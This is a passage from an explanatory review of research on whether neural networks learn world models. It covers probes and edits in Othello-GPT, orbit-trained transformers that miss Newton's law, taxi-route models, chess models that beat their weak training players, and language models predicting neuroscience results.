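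The new labels made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a steering vector for "mine" or "yours". This left an average of 0.10 mistakes, about the same as the step-by-step method. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 mistakes.

Garg shows how much difference the labels make to the evidence. He first measured how well a simple classifier could reconstruct the board from who had placed each disc and when, without computing any flips. This accuracy is the floor, and a probe has to beat it to show that the network tracks flips. The share of the remaining gap that a probe closes is

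(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

With black and white labels, Garg's linear probe scored 74%, below the floor of 80%, so its score was no evidence that the network computes flips. The probe scored 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", against a floor of 81%, which closes 92% of the gap.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a physics model with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The square may be a more natural quantity than the distance itself, because Newton's law of gravity uses it, though it might look like an odd way to represent distance.

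In Othello, researchers could check the network against the correct board, and the better labels differed only slightly from the obvious ones. A network that had learned something nobody knows would be much harder to examine, because researchers would have no labels to train a probe on and might not guess the right concept. A failed probe would then be weak evidence that the network had learned nothing.

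### Other networks

The result doesn't depend on one particular network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar features for the board, and the researchers report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, which links a model's features to the board without labelled examples. They conclude that the models had inferred the layout of the board. Inferring the layout is a weaker achievement than tracking the discs, since a model could probably learn which squares are neighbours from how often they appear close together in the lists.

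Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works even on a one-layer network. But Brodjian and colleagues note that editing the board could have little effect even where a probe was accurate, both in that study's shallow networks and in the late layers of deeper ones. Depth may therefore matter more for whether a network uses the board than for whether a probe can read it.

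### One board or many local rules

Researchers disagree about how the network predicts the next move from the earlier ones. It might apply the rules of Othello to an internal board, as a simple program would. Or it might use thousands of separate rules, each covering a few squares and some of them only usually right.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the model uses local rules to work out the board. They found one early in the network that amounts to "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to whoever played A4". This is a reasonable guess, because a disc played on the edge must have trapped something, probably along that line. But the move may have trapped discs in another direction instead, and then later layers have to correct the mistake.

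The same researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal in Othello. For about three quarters of these patterns, they found an individual neuron in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0) that detects the pattern almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps predict legal moves because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves. The researchers' best guess is that the network is a collection of independent rules like these, though they couldn't rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm.

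In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (November 2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule might be that F5 is empty, E5 is "yours" and D5 is "mine", which makes F5 a legal move.

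Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the effect on the move that pattern makes legal. For the 48 squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern did. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions the network could still predict the move to some extent without them. The researchers think there are other mechanisms they haven't found.

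The network's behavior late in the game also fits the local-rules view. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, so the network can't have derived all of those moves from a board it had already computed. It may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58, whereas a program that applied the rules to a correct board would give them none.

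Supporters of the board view can point out that the board still influences the network's output in the second half of the game, whatever shortcuts the network uses there. When Nanda and colleagues edited boards after move 30, the network made an average of 0.11 mistakes, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

Brodjian and colleagues found that writing a new board into a single layer works best in the middle of the network and fails in the later layers, which compute the legal moves without taking further information from the earlier moves. Both results would be expected if the first half of the network condensed the list of moves into a board and the second half worked only from that board.

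*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) added evidence from networks that each learned two games with different rules. In one pair, trapped discs flip in the first game and disappear in the second. The vectors that edit the network's internal board in one game worked nearly as well in the other, so the network evidently represented both games' boards in a common format rather than a separate one for each.

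The two views may be more compatible than they look. In the opening above, the colour of D5 after the third move depends on its colour after the second, which depends on the first. A game can have 60 such steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't update the finished board from one move to get the next, because the next board has to be nearly ready by the layer where the first is finished. Readers of Lin and colleagues' post argued that any method that fits these constraints will probably look like many local checks done at once. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it.

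One of these readers suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. If so, the collection would amount to an algorithm after all. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes flips in roughly this way, with rules that each specify a square, a direction and the number of discs to flip. That describes the rules of the game compactly, but it doesn't prove that the model learned them all or applies them consistently.

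The evidence suggests that the network uses an internal board, which it computes with a patchwork of rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly describes Othello-GPT as having an internal world model but also relying on brittle heuristics. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) presents a more general "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", which holds that networks often capture real regularities, but in fragments that each work locally and don't add up to a few general principles.

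### Why the championship network did worse

The strongest evidence that a network represents the board comes from the one trained on random games. In tests by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, the network trained on championship games had a less coherent model of the board. Vafa and colleagues have also studied the inductive bias of Othello networks and of a network trained on planetary orbits.

One test compares different lists of moves that lead to the same board. For example, E3, F5, C6, C5, D6 and E3, F5, D6, C5, C6 leave every disc in the same place with the same colour, so the same replies are legal. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa's group found the championship network would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced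 were invalid. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the random-game network passed the coherence tests.

The championship network looks better when judged by probes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, far fewer than in an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes a weak sense of "world model" from a strong one. In the weak sense, researchers can read the state of the world from the network. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, affect the predictions and carry over to new situations. The championship network has a world model in the weak sense, at least approximately, but not in the strong one.

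The random-game network had nearly 180 times as many training games, which may be the whole explanation, but the kind of game probably matters too. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their play fairly well by learning common openings and habits. Random play includes legal moves that good players would avoid, and a network has to work out the rules to predict them. Most real text is more like the championship games, because people write about what interests them and seldom record the dull or unlikely cases that would distinguish a general rule from a habit.

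## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be next year, but his rules did not cover the path of a cannonball. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation covers both. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law or only something like Kepler's rules. The transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it to predict forces, its answers followed no recognisable law. Researchers disagree about what that failure means.

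### What Newton added to Kepler

Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He also found that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the orbit's size.

These rules are enough to continue an orbit from a few past positions. With the Sun at the origin, every point (x, y) on the ellipse satisfies

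r = p − e₁x − e₂y

where r is the distance from the Sun and p, e₁ and e₂ are constants for that orbit. Three observed positions determine the three constants, and the area swept between two observations gives the planet's pace. The calculation involves no masses or forces.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant of nature. Dividing the force by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration, Gm₂/r², from which one can calculate the orbit step by step.

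Kepler's rules imply the inverse-square law of gravity. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period T accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²r/T². If T² = kr³, as Kepler found, the acceleration is 4π²/(kr²). A large enough collection of documents recording orbits therefore implies how gravity weakens with distance, even if none of them mentions gravity.

Kepler's and Newton's methods predict orbits about equally well, but Newton's law also applies to other problems. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an article about the research, lists cannonballs, the tides and satellite launches as examples. Kepler's rules can't handle these because they describe only the shapes and timing of orbits.

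### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions of all the bodies once a week in half of the systems and once every six months in the rest. To turn positions into tokens, they cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token.

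The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new solar systems. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. At a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces and had the network predict the rest, which it did poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. To find out what rule its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of predictions and got five different formulas:

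| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when nothing simple fits, so the cosines in these formulas don't show that the network computes them. But if the network had been applying one law throughout, the five searches should have agreed.

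As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise with an "oracle", a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities to estimate each force from the two most similar cases in its training data. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from these estimates in all five samples.

The oracle had an advantage, though, because the force depends on the planet's mass, m₁, and orbits reveal almost nothing about it. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, since only the distance varies within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move enough to reveal the masses. That network's formula was m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance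 but is still wrong, so missing information about mass is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

### The inductive bias probe

For a more general test that wasn't limited to force, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on many small datasets and checked how each copy extended what it had learned to new inputs. They call this an inductive bias probe. It uses only the model's answers, unlike probes that read a network's internal activations.

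The test defines the state as the facts about the world that determine what can happen next. In Othello, the state is the board and whose turn it is. For orbits, it is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In each small dataset, the answers depend only on the state. A model that has learned to represent inputs by their state should therefore give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, and should be able to give different answers when the states differ.

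Two scores measure this when the answers are 0 or 1. R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them:

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(X) = m_D(X′)) | φ(X) = φ(X′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(X) = m_D(X′)) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ]

X and X′ are two inputs, φ(X) is the state that X leads to, and m_D is the model after fine-tuning on dataset D. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs.

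The simplest world in the study is a line of positions, which the researchers call a lattice. In the MIT article, Vafa compares it to a row of lily pads with a frog that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. A listener who hears only the calls has to work out where the frog is.

Take a row of five pads, with the frog starting on pad 1. The calls R and RRL both put it on pad 2, while RR and RRRL both put it on pad 3. Each dataset gives every pad a label of 0 or 1. The table lists the answers of three imaginary learners for R, RRL, RR and RRRL, in that order:

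| Labels of pads 2 and 3 | Tracks the pad | Uses only the last call | Uses only which calls are legal next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| **R-IB** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **D-IB** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Two same-pad pairs across four datasets give eight comparisons for R-IB. The learner that uses only the last call gives matching answers in four of them, so it scores 0.5. D-IB has 16 comparisons. Even the learner that tracks the pad gives different answers in only eight of these, because random labeling gives pads 2 and 3 the same label half the time. The researchers therefore rescaled their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

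The learner in the last column can't distinguish pad 2 from pad 3, since the frog can move either way from both. The learner would still never predict an illegal call.

### A preference for legal next moves

The researchers tested five kinds of network on lattices and Othello. The transformer can look back at the whole sequence, while the other four update a running summary with each token. All five almost always predicted legal moves. They also scored well on the probe for lattices of two or three positions, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. The table gives the results for five-position lattices and for Othello. Its last two columns split the Othello D-IB by whether the two boards allow the same next moves.

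| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

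Every network was worse at telling apart boards that allowed the same legal moves. A Mamba network fine-tuned to output the whole board showed the same tendency. Its boards often contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Next-move prediction had trained the network to get the legal moves right, so discs that didn't affect those moves mattered less.

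This may be compatible with the evidence that Othello networks have an internal board, which researchers can edit to change the predicted moves. A network may use the board to predict moves but not when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The probe may also be a harsh test. On Othello, a transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 for R-IB and 0.84 for D-IB, so by this measure pretraining didn't help. Yet when the task was to say which player had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the one without pretraining 75%, so pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful about the board.

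Orbital states vary continuously, so the researchers measured how much the transformer's answers differed between two inputs and compared that with how much an oracle's answers differed. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Most of the same researchers had found a similar gap a year earlier. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each set of directions began with the ride's origin and destination. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, one from routes shortest under varying traffic, and one from random routes.

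Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest. But legality can be a very weak test. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that picks columns at random and has no information about the board will make legal moves more than 99% of the time, because the columns take a long time to fill.

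A stricter test, which the championship Othello network failed, is whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model trained on random rides scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the shortest-route model scored 0.10. The street map the researchers drew from the random-ride model's directions had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

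In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the random-ride model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activations that the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection next to the destination, the network usually chose the correct turn from that intersection.

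They concluded that the model represents the map correctly but sometimes fails to track its position on it. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a space of only a few hundred dimensions, and on long rides the signal for the true position can become weaker than the interference from this overlap. In the 2024 test, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, but raised the score for matching continuations only from 0.52 to 0.69.

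The re-analysis also shows that a model can lean towards legal moves and still have a detailed map. The random-ride model represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, just as the Othello networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. This grouping appeared early in training and mostly remained as the model learned to tell the intersections apart. It reduces errors, because a model that confuses two such intersections will still choose a legal turn.

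But the defence doesn't extend to the model trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections with 90% accuracy. The model had learned to find shortest routes, but they could detect no accurate map of the city in it.

### Changing how the network sees an orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law because of the way it received the data. Each axis was divided into 7,000 bins with separate tokens, so the network started with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It had to learn this from the data, and the released network had done so only roughly. The best linear estimate of position from its token vectors accounted for 86% of the variation. Such imprecise positions make it very hard to calculate a force that depends on the inverse square of distance.

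Liu and colleagues built a simpler version in which every star has the same mass, and made three changes:

- They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This removed the problem with bins, but small errors now accumulated until planets fell into the sun or flew off.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best version with bins.
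- They varied how many past positions the network could see.

The first two changes did not produce Newton's law. A network that could see 100 past positions represented the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit), but its R² for the force was only about 0.9. When the context was cut to two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

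The equation of motion explains why two positions have this effect. If **r**(t) is the planet's position and Δt the time between observations, then for short steps

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − (GM **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³) Δt²

where M is the mass of the star. Without the term containing GM, the planet would continue in a straight line at constant speed. That term is the pull of gravity, and it is the only part of the calculation that isn't simple addition. A network with only two positions to work from has to compute something like it. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead.

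Newton's force therefore appeared in the network, but only after the researchers restricted the network using an idea from Newtonian mechanics. The restriction also made its predictions less accurate than those of the long-context network, which averages out noise by fitting an ellipse to many points. Anyone choosing between the two designs by prediction error would have picked the long-context network.

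*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026) takes a more direct approach, adding the correct forces and energies to the training targets of a next-token model. That may well produce better simulators, but it can't test whether a network would discover the force by itself.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning a network to test its knowledge may damage that knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On new kinds of solar system, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

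The fine-tuned network had partly lost its representations of speed and distance, while its representation of mass survived. Internò and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass as the Sun. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system but fits the five odd formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues say they sampled those systems with a wide range of star masses.

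Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network predicted badly, and a linear probe for energy had a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching the network the answer during the test.

So the claim that the orbit network had no usable information about force is probably wrong. But a correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. It corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is lower than the roughly 0.9 that Liu and colleagues got from a network they classify as Keplerian. Force is fairly easy to estimate from any network that encodes distance. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered had a 1/r² term plus an expression in distance and star mass that doesn't belong in Newton's law. Both replies also rely on reading quantities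 from the network, which doesn't prove that it uses them to predict orbits.

### Why ellipses were enough

Fitting the training data required little beyond Kepler's laws. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which is small, and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, the standard formula for a body's position on an ellipse over time. Every planet in all 10 million systems therefore followed an exact ellipse. Once a network could fit these ellipses, learning about forces would not have lowered its loss any further.

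The orbits still implied an inverse-square acceleration, as the short derivation from Kepler's rules shows. But training rewards a network only for predicting the data. If a rule that is easier to learn predicts equally well, the network may never find the deeper one, however many examples it sees. This would change if the easier rule failed on some of the data. For example, planets heavy enough to disturb each other's orbits would depart from their ellipses. Learning about forces would then improve the network's predictions, though it might still learn a patchwork of corrections instead.

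*Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) found a similar gap in simulators of simple mechanical systems, where the total energy should stay constant. One model predicted the motion with a low average error, but the energy in its predictions fluctuated at least 7,500 times as much as in the correct simulations. In another experiment, networks trained to find any quantity that stays constant over time failed to identify the energy of a pendulum or a mass on a spring unless the researchers gave them some correct energy values. Many quantities stay constant, and the training task did not single out energy.

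### Models that have read about Newton

It is unclear how far results from a network trained only on coordinates apply to large language models, whose training data includes physics textbooks. These models don't have to infer Newton's law, because the textbooks state it, but they do have to recognise when it applies.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on three leading models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system the masses are fixed, so the force is a constant divided by r². Most of the predictions for the other positions were nonetheless poor. All three models could presumably have recited Newton's law, so they probably failed to connect it with the numbers. But they also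 had to write out hundreds of values, so some errors may have been arithmetic slips. The test covered only five solar systems, too few to tell which explanation is right.

Researchers have also invented new physics to test whether such models can find a law that no textbook contains. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which gravity weakens with r^1.5 instead of r², so reciting Newton's law gives the wrong answer. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) had eleven leading models investigate simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. The models chose experiments, studied the resulting paths, and submitted an explanation and a program that implemented the law. By May 2026, the strongest models had succeeded in half the worlds, but they consistently failed where they had to uncover a hidden structure.

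That is much further than the orbit network got, but the task differed in ways that probably matter. The models knew they were looking for a law, could write out their reasoning, and could run experiments to rule out rules that merely fitted the data so far. They still had trouble judging their own ideas. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, models sometimes came up with a better law than the one they finally chose.

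## Models that do better than each of their sources: chess and neuroscience

Unlike the simulated orbits, human writing contains many mistakes, and next-token prediction rewards a model for reproducing them. Even so, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a model trained on the games of weak chess players can play better than any of them, because different players make different mistakes.

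### Chess learned from weak players

The researchers trained transformers with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model, and left out all games by anyone rated higher. The models received only the moves and the result of each game, as text, with no board, rules or information about who was stronger. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of known strength. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

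The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. That is a large gain for the model capped at 1000, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score over 90% against them. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The gain depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model picks from the probabilities it has computed. If pᵢ is the probability of move i, then at temperature τ the model plays that move with probability

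pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the humans would. As the temperature approaches 0, it nearly always plays the move to which it gives the highest probability. The two successful models reached 1500 at a temperature of 0.001 and beat their caps only at low temperatures.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat its best source at a temperature of 1, if all the sources contribute equally to every position. Its choices are then an average of the players' choices, so its expected score R is the average of theirs:

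R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(playerᵢ) ≤ the highest R(playerᵢ)

### Why a low temperature works like a vote

Suppose three players face a position with one good move and three tempting blunders. Each finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise falls for a favourite blunder:

| | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B | Blunder C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
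| Player 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Model, temperature 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Model, temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every player blunders more often than not, yet the good move is the most common one overall because the blunders split the remaining votes. A low-temperature copy of any single player here would blunder every time. (If one player's mistakes were scattered at random, a low temperature would be enough to remove them without any other players.)

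Pooling removes mistakes that differ between people, but it amplifies mistakes that most people make. Suppose all three players tend to make the same blunder, so the model gives the good move 40% and the blunder 60%. At a low temperature, the model blunders every time, which makes it worse than each of the players it learned from.

The chess results fit this account. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the moves made in 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This pattern would be expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder.

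The researchers think the 1500-capped model failed because its training games were less varied. They measured variety by the entropy of players' moves in common positions, and it fell as the cap rose. Players below 1500 may agree more on their moves, including the bad ones, than players below the lower caps do. But this explanation rests on only three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. The two successful models also ended at about the same strength despite their different caps, so 1500 may be near the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position.

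No single game in the data shows which move is best, but the games together indicate which one probably is. The models therefore learned something the data only implied, but many stronger players already know it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

They also tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the answers, but the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

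### Specialists, and what happens to shared misconceptions

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison by simulating the writers. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert a mixture of correct and false beliefs, and fine-tuned language models on what the experts wrote. They distinguish three ways a model can do better than its sources.

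The vote that explains the chess result is called "skill denoising". When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right, a model trained on their data answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts knew any given fact, and the other 80 had independent false beliefs that seldom agreed, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to 20%.

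"Skill selection" can work even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write more about what they know. Imagine that 90 laypeople each mention a legal rule once and all get it wrong in the same way, while ten lawyers each mention it correctly 20 times. The correct version then accounts for 200 of 290 mentions, or 69%, although 90% of the people are wrong. The model counts texts rather than heads. For two experts a and b, the condition for beating both is

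E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where rₐ(x) is how well expert a answers question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a. In other words, whoever knows more about a topic must also tend to write more about it.

In the simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts. But even at the least favourable setting, the simulated experts were five times as likely to write down a fact from a topic they knew completely as one from a topic they knew nothing about. By contrast, many real subjects attract more writing from people who are wrong than from people who are right.

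Only the third way, "skill generalization", produces an answer that none of the experts knows. The model has to combine a fact one expert knows with a fact another knows, as in the two-hop questions about invented couples. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 34% of these questions right when it answered directly and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

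### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

Scientific papers are also imperfect sources, because studies are noisy and some don't replicate. No neuroscientist can read them all. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can combine this literature well enough to predict findings they haven't seen.

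Their test, BrainBench, has 200 items made from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result. The new version might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases" throughout. The test-taker picks the real abstract from each pair, so random guessing would score about 50%.

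The human participants were 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. The researchers didn't ask the 15 language models a question at all. They measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the lower one as its choice:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here t is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. An average loss of three bits per token gives a perplexity of 8.

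The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Human accuracy was only 66.2% even among the 20% of answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the item. Every model beat the human average, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Training one of the 7-billion-parameter models further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers added about 3 percentage points.

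The models may have memorised some of the answers, since some abstracts or early drafts could have been in the training data. To check, Luo and colleagues compared how well each model predicted a passage with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not, but the check is weak for scientific papers, because papers known to be in a model's training data mostly didn't show the pattern either. Stronger evidence is that the models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have been in the training data, than on later ones. The best evidence is that a small model, which the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers with all BrainBench items excluded, also beat the human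 experts.

The models relied on more than the wording of the altered sentences. Their accuracy dropped sharply without the rest of the abstract, and it also dropped when the researchers replaced parts of the abstract with sentences from other papers in the same subfield.

The models could still have had help from the abstract itself. The researchers wrote the background and methods knowing how the study had turned out, and may have chosen what to mention accordingly. Someone planning an experiment has no such text. So the 81% accuracy probably overstates how much of the result the earlier literature implied.

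The comparison is also between a model that has pooled thousands of papers and people who answered alone. If neuroscientists are right 63.4% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 of them would be right about 82% of the time. Neuroscientists surely share some misconceptions, so reaching 82% would take more than 11 of them, and it might not be possible with any number. But the models' lead over a group of experts is probably smaller than their lead over one expert.

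Humans and models make different mistakes. The correlation between which items humans and a model found difficult was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. The models were also more accurate when the difference in perplexity was large, so that difference could serve as a measure of confidence. Luo and colleagues report that combining human and model judgements on BrainBench is more accurate than using either alone, as the voting account would predict. Adding a second language model instead of a human should help less, because models tend to find the same items difficult.

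How the models do this is unclear, but Luo and colleagues suspect that they combine many weak signals from across the field rather than reasoning from the methods to the result. A follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), partly supports this. Models trained on neuroscience text with the order reversed also did very well on BrainBench, though they could hardly have followed an argument as a human reader does.

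### Forecasts of other experiments

Behavioural science has produced similar results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts by GPT models and human experts for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects. The pooled forecasts of 119 experts reached 0.87, so GPT-4 only matched the experts as a group. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.07.

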